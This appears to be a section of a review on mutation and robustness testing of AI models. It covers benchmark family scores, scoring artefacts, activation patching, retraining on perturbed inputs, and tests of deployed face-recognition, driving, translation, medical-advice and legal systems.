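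Any imperfect model will score lower when it needs 16 right answers instead of one, so a lower score alone doesn't establish Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that single attempts hide a lack of reliability. If errors were independent and 3% of answers were wrong, the family score would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. For Astra, which got 97.8% of single attempts right, the same calculation gives 70%. The real scores are more than 20 points higher in both cases because the errors cluster in a few families. In the families that the top models did not pass, roughly a fifth of their answers were wrong, while in the rest nearly all were right. These models therefore have particular weak spots rather than making random errors on every kind of easy question.

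The family score does not distinguish failures on particular variants from inconsistent answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model attempts each prompt four times. In one family of four prompts, it always answers three correctly and always fails the fourth. In another, it answers each prompt correctly three times out of four. It gets 12 of 16 answers right in each family and fails both, but only the first family shows that changing the question affects accuracy. Kelly and colleagues also define pass⁴ for a single prompt, which requires four correct attempts at the same wording. Comparing it with the family score helps to separate the two kinds of failure.

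The researchers' method of choosing seeds makes the scores lower than they would be on ordinary simple questions. They tried every candidate four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts was wrong. A family score of 85.8% therefore doesn't estimate how often a top model handles everyday tasks reliably. Some seeds may also have qualified because of a single chance error.

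According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each final seed correctly, and their average accuracy was 90.8%, lower than that of the top models on single attempts. If people's errors were independent, they would get all 16 answers right only 21% of the time. Their errors probably cluster too, so the real figure would be higher, but we can't tell whether people would beat the best models on the all-correct score without measuring it.

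*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 of the 136 families include images. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text and symbolic tasks.

Astra's score has a margin of error of about 4.5 points because the test includes only 136 families. The researchers estimated such margins by resampling whole families rather than individual prompts. This is the right choice because a model that fails one prompt in a family is more likely to fail the others, so four related prompts provide less evidence than four unrelated ones.

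### Correct answers marked wrong

Some results in Brittlebench suggest a problem with scoring. Its scoring program accepts an answer only if the model puts an option's letter between two answer tags. When the prompt included solved examples and quotation marks at each end, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 10.7%. Guessing would give 20% to 25% on most of these benchmarks, so many of the model's responses almost certainly lacked an answer in the required form.

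Llama-3.3-70B scored 54% on unchanged problems from GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark, and 66% after augmentation. But Zhu and colleagues found that the same model solved 95% of a set of GSM8K problems. The model therefore probably lost most of the points in the first test because of the prompt or the form of the answers, not because of arithmetic.

A strict scorer can also correctly reject an answer without showing why the model failed. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level changes cut Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. Models copied the damaged words into their programs, for example writing "numbe r" for the variable "number". Such a program doesn't run, but its logic may be sound.

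Hua and colleagues tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the option labels. They scored the responses first with conventional methods and then with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the correct answer and judged whether each response meant the same thing.

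On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point and model rankings became more consistent. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the same four models under both methods.

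| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |

By contrast, the conventional scorer for MATH, a collection of competition problems, recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. With all seven models, the correlation using this scorer was 0.96, the same as with the judge, so a carefully written program can score answers as well as a language model. Hochlehnert and colleagues likewise recommend checking whether two expressions are equivalent instead of requiring identical text.

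In the multiple-choice results, however, the two scoring methods measured different things. The conventional method took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, while the judge scored what the model wrote. The large fluctuations show that the option probabilities are a poor guide to the model's written answers, so the conventional method is a faulty measure of how a chatbot will respond. The fluctuations are still a real problem for software that uses the probabilities directly.

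Better scoring did not remove all the sensitivity to templates. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked in all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27% (48% on GPQA), at least one template changed the result. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates matter little. That is true of average accuracy, because gains and losses largely cancel, but for the 27%, whether a user who asks once gets a correct answer depends on the template.

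Some of that 27% comes from the number of templates, since one different result out of 12 is enough to count. Probably little of it is run-to-run variation, because Hua and colleagues always had the models pick the most likely token. Running one template 12 times would measure that variation.

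## Why mutants fail: evidence from model internals and from retraining

A mutant that fails on every repeated run shows that a model is sensitive to the change, but not why. To find the cause, some researchers compare the model's internal values on the seed and the mutant, and others retrain the model on mutants to see which failures disappear.

### Following a changed answer through the layers

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) paired each of 677 problems from GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, with one mutant. They replaced people's names in 341 problems and changed how numbers were written in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The table gives the percentage of problems for which a model solved the original but failed the mutant.

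| Model | All mutants | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1 | 27.3 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5 | 23.5 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 | 18.2 | 39.6 |

These flip rates are shares of all the problems, so they would be higher as shares of the initially correct answers. The 63.1% is hard to believe, because Mistral-7B must have solved at least that share of the seeds. A later version of the model solved only 59.6% of GSM8K problems in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026). If the earlier version was no better, replacing a dollar sign with a word made it fail nearly every problem it had solved. A scoring program that rejected "5 dollars" where it expected "5" could produce the same result. Accuracy on the seeds would help settle the matter, but Han and colleagues do not report it.

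Han and colleagues traced the failures with the logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers and normally predicts the next token from the last layer's output only. The logit lens converts every layer's output into a prediction in the same way, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. They recorded the first layer at which the seed and the mutant led to different predictions. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, this was layer 9.1 on average when the answer flipped and 11.6 when it did not. The other two models also diverged about two layers earlier when the answer flipped.

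This difference is too small to predict individual failures well. If you took one flipped and one unflipped problem at random and guessed that the one that diverged earlier was the flipped one, you would be right 54% to 61% of the time, depending on the model. Counting how often the gap between the two runs grows from one layer to the next works better for two of the models, but is still right at most 68% of the time.

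### Restoring the seed's activity

An early divergence might cause the wrong answer or merely accompany it. To test which, researchers use activation patching, copying internal values from the seed's run into the mutant's, as Zhu and colleagues did with typos. Han and colleagues patched one layer at a time for 60 flipped answers per model. This restored 43 answers in Llama-3-8B, three in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that Llama's failures are concentrated in a few layers, while the other models' are spread across many.

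Faulty patching could give the same result. "$5" and "5 dollars" may contain different numbers of tokens, in which case the copied activations can land on the wrong word. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore patched only mutants with exactly as many tokens as their seeds, which excluded typos from the test. As a different check, Labiosa and colleagues patched every layer at once, which should restore nearly every answer. It restored 90% in Llama-3-8B but only 67% in Qwen2.5-7B and at most 65% in Mistral-7B, so they treated the results for the latter two models as exploratory. Han and colleagues' patching failed in the same two model families.

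Some recoveries may also be luck. Han and colleagues set the output of parts of the network to zero, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, this restored up to 29 of the 60 answers, although zeros carry no information about the seed. An answer counted as restored if this worked at any one of the model's 28 layers. In a larger Qwen model, Labiosa and colleagues restored 20.5% of answers by patching in random numbers. Some wrong answers are apparently so close to the boundary that almost any disturbance can correct them.

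Labiosa and colleagues also compared how far each layer's numbers had moved with how often patching that layer restored the answer. They used typos, scanning errors and four other kinds of change. In the two models that passed their check, the correlation was between −0.72 and −0.88, meaning that patching restored the answer more often in layers whose numbers had moved less. Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation rests on the equivalent of three to five independent points, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, there was no sign in either model that the most disturbed layers are the ones to repair. In Llama-3-8B the disturbance grows with depth, so the large changes in late layers probably result from small changes in early ones.

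Patching is impractical as an everyday repair because it needs the seed, which a user who types a mutant hasn't supplied. Han and colleagues instead tried adding the average difference between seed and mutant activity. This corrected 12.2% of the flipped answers in Llama-3-8B, 7.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and 5.2% in Mistral-7B. They see this ranking as support for their account of where the failures lie, but the gap between Llama and Qwen could be due to chance.

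Labiosa and colleagues trained small add-on modules at different depths. On GSM8K, the modules did the most harm in the early layers identified by patching, because a change there also disturbs every later layer on clean inputs. A related method seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 points, but the gain became a loss of 3.5 points when the researchers allowed longer answers, because the scoring program had been treating unfinished answers as empty.

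A successful patch shows that restoring activity at one place in the model is enough to bring back the right answer, but not why the mutation disturbed that activity or whether a permanent change there would help.

### Weaker signals of truth

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked whether a mutation makes a model's knowledge harder to find inside it. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. On simple, unaltered statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B ranked a true statement above a false one at least 96% of the time.

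The researchers then added typos or stray punctuation, inverted the word order in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, so a lower score does not simply mean that an old probe had never met such text. To measure how unfamiliar the text was, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Across ten models, the probes generally did worse as perplexity rose, including on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

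Two results suggest that unfamiliar wording is not the whole explanation. Translation weakened the signal without measurably raising perplexity. Topics with more familiar wording were also not reliably more robust. The signal for American history faded quickly, while the signal for electrical engineering held up better even though its wording was less familiar to begin with.

Haller and colleagues conclude that fragile knowledge probably contributes to fragile answers. Their evidence is a correlation, though, and a probe can pick up a signal that the model never uses. Another reason for caution is that the link between the difficulty probe from the AIMO contest and robustness reversed on a different set of problems. A stronger test would boost the truth signal on a mutant and check whether the model recovers the right answer.

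### Retraining on distorted images

If a model fails on mutants because it has seen too few of them, training on more should help. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues tested this in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They trained copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from scratch to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories. They trained each copy on one distortion, such as rotation, low contrast or noise.

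The specialised networks consistently beat people on the distortion they were trained on. On other distortions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and lowered accuracy in others. One network was trained on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. When tested on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount, it scored close to the 6% expected from guessing, even though the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

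Training a network on many kinds of distortion did not prepare it for a new one. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on every type of image in their experiment except one kind of noise. It did well on all eight types it was trained on, so it could handle many distortions at once, but it scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

The same doubt applies to training with erased regions. Jain and colleagues' retrained ResNet handled missing patches better, but they tested it with the same kind of gap they had used in training. The result is therefore no evidence that it would handle a bottle or a hand in front of the object.

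### Retraining language models

In language, too, most of the reported gains are for mutations that were in the training data. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, mutated only the instruction, such as "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text", and not the text it referred to. They used 2,882 pairs of damaged and original texts to train a model to restore damaged instructions before answering. This removed 59% of the average performance loss caused by the mutants but lowered accuracy on clean instructions from 80.1% to 79.1%.

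Asking the untrained model to restore the instruction, repeatedly if necessary, removed 44% of the loss. Training helped with synonym swaps, reducing the relative loss of accuracy from 12.5% to 7.2%, but it increased the loss on letter edits from 1.5% to 3.0%. The training data contained both kinds of change, so the study tested new tasks but not new mutations.

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on instructions with misspelt, missing, added, replaced or shuffled words, then tested them on the same kinds of damage. When every instruction in the MMLU exam was damaged, models trained entirely on damaged instructions scored only 0.1 to 1.4 points higher than models trained on clean ones. Accuracy on the clean exam hardly changed. Llama-70B had the best result, but it still lost 5.8 points to the damage,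 compared with 6.7 after clean training.

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, tested models on kinds of mutation left out of training. They mutated the English descriptions of programming tasks by changing characters, swapping or inserting words, or rewriting whole sentences. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems that StarCoderBase-1B, a small code model, solved after different kinds of extra training.

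| Extra training | Clean | Character mutants | Word mutants | Sentence mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Clean text | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Character mutants | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word mutants | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Sentence mutants | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| All three kinds | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Most of the improvement came from extra training on clean text. Compared with that extra clean training, training on character mutants raised scores on character mutants by 1.3 points and lowered them by 2.3 to 3.4 points everywhere else. Training on word mutants did not help with word mutants. Training on the mixture gave the best overall results, but the test has only 161 problems, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

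Liu and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the accuracy drop as a share of accuracy on clean inputs. For character mutants, this fell from 33% after clean training to 13% after training on character mutants. Nearly two-thirds of that fall comes from the model's lower accuracy on clean inputs after training on mutants.

Repairs to a model's layers may carry over to more kinds of mutation. *CREME* (2025) edits selected layers of a code model and reports some improvement on all 20 kinds of mutation tested, with smaller gains on reworded sentences than on single-word changes.

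Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) ran the most demanding test for paraphrases in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They trained four models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on many wordings of the instructions for 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets with new kinds of task. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure word overlap with the right answer. For Llama3.2-1B, the average score with each task's worst wording rose from 0.210 to 0.363. The gap between the best and worst wordings was still 40% to 57% of performance across models and training methods. For Llama3.1-8B, several of the methods lowered scores with the worst wordings.

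The researchers also tried two training methods meant to make a model treat different wordings alike. One penalised differences between the model's outputs, and the other pulled together its internal representations of prompts with the same meaning. The second method clearly separated prompts by meaning when the right answer followed the prompt, as it did in training, but most of that separation disappeared when it was measured at the end of the prompt, before any answer. Neither method reliably beat plain training on varied wordings, which suggests that a model can learn to satisfy a measure of consistency without becoming more consistent on new tasks.

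### Four explanations compared

Most mutation tests can't show on their own why a model failed. As *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) points out, a changed problem usually also tests subject knowledge, multi-step reasoning and handling of ambiguity or distractions. To choose between explanations, a tester needs cases where those explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
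|---|---|
| Damaged tokens | Splitting a correctly spelt word into unusual tokens does as much harm as misspelling it |
| Surface cues | The answer changes when only a familiar cue changes, and stays the same when the meaning changes but the cue remains |
| Memorised test items | Mutations do more harm to published problems than to equally hard new ones |
| Too few relevant training examples | Training on one mutation fixes it on new seeds but leaves other mutations as harmful as before |

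Damaged tokens probably explain part of the harm from typos, because restoring the tokens' content helped in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, while correcting the "attention diversion" alone did not. But scanning errors also broke up words and did little harm. Broken words also can't explain why models fail after a punctuation change or a paraphrase in ordinary words.

Memorisation of test items is a weaker general explanation. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so memorisation could explain the flips Han and colleagues found, but they had no new problems for comparison. Długosz and colleagues reran GSM-Symbolic and found little sign of memorisation in most models. Geirhos and colleagues' networks failed on unfamiliar noise even though they had not trained on the test pictures.

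There is better evidence that models rely on surface cues. If they do, they should fail both on paraphrases, which preserve the correct answer, and on contrast sets, which change it, and they fail on both. Haller and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, but a general difficulty with unfamiliar text would produce much the same pattern.

A lack of relevant training examples best explains the failures on distorted images and those of Belinkov and Bisk's translation systems, which learned to handle the kinds of errors they were trained on and few others. The evidence for language models is mixed. StarCoderBase-1B improved on mutants mainly through training on clean programming tasks, so too little exposure to damaged text was not the main cause of its failures.

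Retraining on mutants can work by supplying missing examples or by making surface cues less useful, so its success does not prove that missing examples were the original cause. Testing the retrained model on unseen kinds of mutation helps to separate these explanations, because a model that has learned to rely on meaning should improve on those too. The image networks mostly did not, and the small code model improved only slightly when trained on rewritten sentences. Repeating Geirhos and colleagues' leave-one-out experiment on a large current language model, with newly written seeds, would be a much stronger test.

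## Tests of systems in use, and comparison with naturally occurring errors

Nearly all the tests so far sent benchmark items straight to a model. Most people encounter AI models inside products, such as a passport gate or a translation website, where other software prepares the input and acts on the answer. A test can be artificial because researchers use a bare model to imitate a product, because a program inserts errors that nobody made, or both.

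### Face-recognition services

Zhu and colleagues ran their datamorphic test of face recognition on four real products. Tencent, Baidu and Face++ offered theirs as online services, so the researchers sent photographs to them over the internet, as a customer's software would. They ran the fourth, the open-source SeetaFace, on their own computer. An edited photograph passed if its similarity to the original was at least 80. SeetaFace's average was barely above 80, so it probably failed on a large share of the edited photographs. Face++ averaged 93.1 and Baidu 94.8.

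Zhu and colleagues left out of the results any requests that returned no score, either because the service found no face in the picture or because the connection timed out. Excluding timeouts is reasonable if the aim is to test the recognition model, but finding no face is itself a recognition failure. A traveller at a passport gate would be unable to get through in either case. In the researchers' later tool, Morphy, the code that calls Baidu's service records a similarity of zero whenever the call fails, so a broken connection looks the same as a complete mismatch.

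A test that requires a high score also can't detect a service that rates all faces as similar. Morphy therefore includes a second test, in which each seed is a pair of photographs of different people. If a service can tell the two people apart in the original photographs, it should still do so when one photograph is mutated.

### Driving software and translation

DeepTest (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) added rain, fog and changes of lighting to pictures from a car's camera. The steering angle should have stayed roughly the same. According to Zhu and colleagues, DeepTest found many errors in three of the best entries in a contest run by the online-teaching company Udacity, and many of these errors could have led to fatal crashes. The models were not products and did not steer a real car during the test. Zhu and colleagues add that it is unclear how the DeepTest team chose its seeds.

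In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, Zhou and Sun (2019) tested the part of Baidu's industrial Apollo software that finds obstacles in the cloud of points measured by a car's laser scanner. The software should report only obstacles inside a region of interest around the road. Zhou and Sun added random points outside that region and expected the software to find at least as many obstacles as before. In 1,000 recorded scenes, it found fewer in 2.7% of cases after 10 added points, 12.1% after 100 and 33.5% after 1,000. A scene normally has over 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was about 1% or less. The Apollo team confirmed the error and suggested further training on augmented data. The test does not show how often a car would have crashed, because a moving car scans its surroundings many times a second and also has other sensors.

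In *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, He, Meister and Su (2020) tested the public versions of Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator. They replaced one word of an English sentence with a similar word and expected the two translations to have the same grammatical structure. From 200 seed sentences, they found 64 real problems in Google's service and 70 in Microsoft's. About 30% of the reported problems were false alarms. Some are to be expected, because a good translator sometimes has to change a sentence's structure to suit a new noun.

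### Patient messages

People who are ill, anxious or writing in a second language write differently from exam authors. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of patients' questions as seeds. One contained 61 questions with summaries of cancer patients, which GPT-4 had generated, and the other contained 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The researchers left out cases in which the patient's sex mattered medically.

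Their nine operators inserted typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, put the text in lower case or capitals, swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the tone uncertain or colourful. Four models, including GPT-4, answered each message. The researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician or have a medical resource such as a laboratory test, which are recommendations that these edits should not change.

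The models sometimes changed their advice when given the same message twice. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore measured how often advice changed between repeated runs of the seed and subtracted that rate from the rate for mutants. For example, if advice changes for 15% of mutants and 8% of repeated seeds, the mutation accounts for 7 percentage points. The table gives their results for advice on managing at home, in percentage points above the rate for repeated runs.

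| Operator | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

All the figures are statistically significant except the 1.0 for typing errors, so typos made the advice less stable without clearly pushing it towards less care. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage for all nine operators. That is close to the study's rate of changes in either direction, but the study's average increase in changes towards self-management was about 5 points.

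The last two columns count changes in one direction only, so they do not show that patients received less care overall. Overall accuracy did not change, which implies that about as many wrong recommendations became right as right ones became wrong. The changes can still harm a patient whom the model now wrongly tells to stay at home. Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

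In a separate test, the models diagnosed 1,333 written cases, either from the full description or through simulated conversations. Seven operators lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5 points with the full description and 7.6 points in conversations of several turns. These drops are practically the same, although Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that conversation makes the problem worse. Swapping gender, adding typos and removing capitals also lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. Such uniform drops could come from a difference between batches of runs, so repeating the seeds would be a useful control here too.

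The health-records company Epic had already deployed GPT-4 to help clinicians communicate with patients. The researchers imitated this use by calling the models directly, without Epic's software or a clinician who might correct a draft.

### What physicians make of the same changes

The two tone operators changed the advice about managing at home most often, but they are the least clearly valid. A language model wrote the mutants, and a message that sounds more desperate may give a doctor reason to act differently. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which uses the same kinds of change, gives example instructions for such operators. The gender-swap instruction tells the model to change nothing else, while the colourful-language instruction tells it to make the patient sound more expressive.

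*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians, using the gender and tone mutations but not the typo or spacing ones. Three physicians judged each seed case, and their majority decision served as the correct answer for the seed and its mutants. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

GPT-4o gave the right answer on 91.7% of the seeds and the physicians on 90.5%. With a colourful tone, GPT-4o lost 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the seeds but never lost more than 3.6 points. The physicians' 90.5% is inflated because each physician's own vote counted toward the majority answer used as the key. They didn't have this advantage on the mutants, so the comparison probably overstates how much the mutations affected them.

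To exclude mutants whose medical meaning might have changed, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same for seed and mutant. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the four operators, in percentage points.

| | Average | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
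| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The cases were chosen because physicians agreed on them, which makes the physicians look stable by design, so the results are not a fair comparison of doctors and models. They are still good evidence about the models, which changed their advice on cases that most of the doctors treated the same way. Some mutants may still be invalid, because a doctor would answer "yes" to a visit whether the patient should be seen tonight or next week, and the answer would not show that difference in urgency.

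The two studies seem to differ on the direction of the errors. The warning in 2025 was of too little care, whereas in 2026 most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the mutations often increased this excess. The studies used different models and some different mutation operators. The 2025 study's measures of harm also counted only changes towards less care, so they could not have shown a rise in unnecessary care. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

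### Legal questions from people without lawyers

In US state courts, about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed each year involve at least one person without a lawyer. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that legal benchmarks are weak evidence of how well AI would serve these people, because legal experts have already selected and ordered the facts in each question.

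One demonstration tested three small OpenAI models on mutated versions of 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law-school exams. One mutation operator put a typo in every second, third or fourth word. Others surrounded the question with 20 or 60 sentences about beautiful scenery, or inserted two such sentences between consecutive sentences of the question. None of these changes should alter the right answer. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed. Several of GPT-4.1-nano's answers began with a remark about a likely typo.

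With only 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to ten points, so a change in the ranking of three models is weak evidence. Lou and Shin call the results far from definitive. Some mutants may also be invalid. In the paper's printed example, a letter swap turns "on demand" into "no demand" in a question about a contract.

A more serious limitation is that the mutants resemble a law exam with typing errors rather than a tenant's account of an eviction. In a survey that Lou and Shin cite, US judges and court clerks complained that people without lawyers leave out important facts or bury them in a long story. Some mutants bury facts in filler sentences, but none of the operators removes a fact.

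Lou and Shin also cite an experiment with better material, in which lay people and lawyers drafted legal claims from the same sets of facts. Retired judges generally rated the lay drafts lower. A tester could treat the lawyer's draft as the seed and the lay draft as a natural mutant. A model should give the same advice for both or, if the lay draft omits an essential fact, ask for it.

### Artificial and natural changes to images

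The largest comparison between artificial and natural changes comes from image classification. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, studied 204 models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions used artificial damage such as noise, blur and fog, and others used unaltered photographs. Researchers built one of the unaltered sets, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original ImageNet collection procedure. People classify the old and new pictures about equally well, but models do worse on the new ones.

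A more accurate model usually does better on every test set, which can make it look more robust than it is. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues used 78 models with ordinary training to fit a curve, β, that predicts accuracy on the new pictures from accuracy on the standard ones. They then defined

effective robustness = accuracy on new pictures − β(accuracy on standard pictures)

Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard pictures typically score 68% on the new ones. A model that scores 80% and 70% then has an effective robustness of two points.

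For models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to artificial damage had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which means it accounts for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial pixel noise, the correlation was −0.05. Training on far more pictures sometimes helped, but at most it reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the conclusion that artificial tests are a poor guide to natural failures. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every method that improved results on ImageNet-C, the standard set of artificially damaged pictures, also improved results on these. Training on strongly distorted photographs also cut a ResNet-50's error rate on paintings, toys and other depictions of familiar objects from 63.9% to 53.2%, while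 its error rate on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%.

Other natural changes were harder to prepare for. A network trained on pictures of shopfronts in North America misclassified 27% of new pictures from there and 57% of pictures from France. The best of four methods of training on altered pictures lowered the error rate for France only to 55%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested how well networks recognize partly hidden clothes in photographs. On heavily covered clothes, an ordinary network scored 41.2 out of 100. Training on pictures with erased rectangles raised this to 42.6, and training on pictures restyled as paintings raised it to 43.2. Both methods raised the score on ordinary test pictures by a similar amount, so training with artificial gaps did not specifically help with real occlusion.

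Together, the two papers suggest that an artificial change predicts failures under a natural change mainly when both affect pictures in a similar way. Artificial blur is a reasonable guide to how models handle real blur, but not to how they handle French architecture or a new collection of clear photographs. This is consistent with the results of Taori and colleagues, who averaged many kinds of damage and found that some kinds predicted natural failures better than others.

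The evidence from blurry photographs is also weaker than it first appears, because larger models, which were among the methods that helped, do better on most pictures, blurred or not. Taori and colleagues' measure removes this effect. Both studies predate current vision-language models, which are trained on much larger and more varied collections of pictures.

### Artificial and natural changes to text

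The comparison between synthetic and natural misspellings in machine translation gave mixed results, as training on synthetic errors helped much more in German than in Czech. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used Wikipedia's edit history to look for natural changes of every kind. Many reading-comprehension benchmarks take their passages from Wikipedia. The researchers paired an old version of each passage with the next version, using the first as the seed and the second as the mutant. They kept a mutant only if, for at least one question, all the accepted answers still appeared in the passage.

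The edits did little harm to 16 small BERT-type models. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage does not answer, their scores fell by 0.4% to 1.5%. Some of the damage does not show in the averages, as was also the case when Siro and Ajayi swapped names in the same dataset. DistilBERT's score, for example, fell by 2.8% on answerable questions but rose by 1.7% on unanswerable ones.

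Wu and colleagues then compared passages where a model failed after the edit with passages where every model succeeded. The type of edit made no clear difference. Improvements to the writing sometimes caused errors, and vandalism sometimes led a model to the right answer. The location of the edit mattered more, as the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the successes but only 34.5% of the failures. This fits the finding that typos do the most harm when they fall in an important part of a question.

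It may also mean that some of the mutants are invalid. An editor can remove the sentence that made a name the answer but leave the name elsewhere in the passage. Wu and colleagues report that the edits hardly affected human readers, so invalid mutants probably do not explain most of the failures.

Training on synthetic changes made the small models more robust to the natural edits, sometimes more than training on natural edits did. This is encouraging for developers, but it does not show that a synthetic test can predict which model will do best on natural text. Wikipedia edits are also a poor substitute for the errors in hurried messages, because most editors are trying to improve the text.

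For a closer comparison, an editor could correct the spelling and layout of real messages without changing their content. Each corrected version would be a seed, and the original would be a mutant with natural errors. A program could then add the same number of artificial typos to the seed, and the tester could check whether the two mutants cause failures on the same questions and in the same models. The Reddit posts in the patient-message study would be suitable for this.

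The face-recognition test compared artificial and natural changes across four systems, but its correlation of 0.99 is weak evidence. With so few systems, one that does much worse than the rest can produce a high correlation almost by itself, and SeetaFace's average on the mutants was nearly 13 points below the next lowest.

### What a live test adds and loses

A test of a working product includes everything around the model. In the face-recognition test, this meant dropped connections and pictures in which the service found no face, which a test that starts with a cropped portrait would miss. The surroundings can also make a good model fail. Hendrycks and colleagues mention clinics in Thailand where a program for detecting diabetic eye disease, tuned in the laboratory, did worse in everyday use. The surroundings can prevent harm too, for example when a nurse notices bad advice before it reaches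 the patient. *Sense and Sensitivity* acknowledges that its test can't measure this, because no clinician worked with the models' recommendations.

The main drawback of testing a system in use is that the tester has less control over what is being tested. A supplier can change an online service at any time, and outsiders often can't tell which version they are testing. Morphy can record a test as a script and replay it with the same pictures, which would show whether a service's scores have changed, but not whether the supplier replaced the model or only changed how the service prepares photographs. To keep such changes from distorting a comparison, a tester can alternate seeds and mutants in the same session and record the date and any version number the service reports.

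Sometimes the inputs also become unavailable. Hendrycks and colleagues took their shopfront pictures from Google Street View and could keep each copy of the dataset for only 30 days, so they had to limit that experiment to a few training methods, and nobody can later repeat it on the same copy.

The risk of harming patients also limits what testers may do. Sending invented emergencies to a working clinic would take staff away from patients, and adding errors to a real patient's message could affect that person's care. A hospital could instead run the model on copies of incoming messages while its staff handle the originals. This would provide natural errors and real clinical decisions for comparison, and the hospital could also test mutants of the same messages without risk to patients. It would not show how staff or patients respond to the model's advice, because nobody would act on it.
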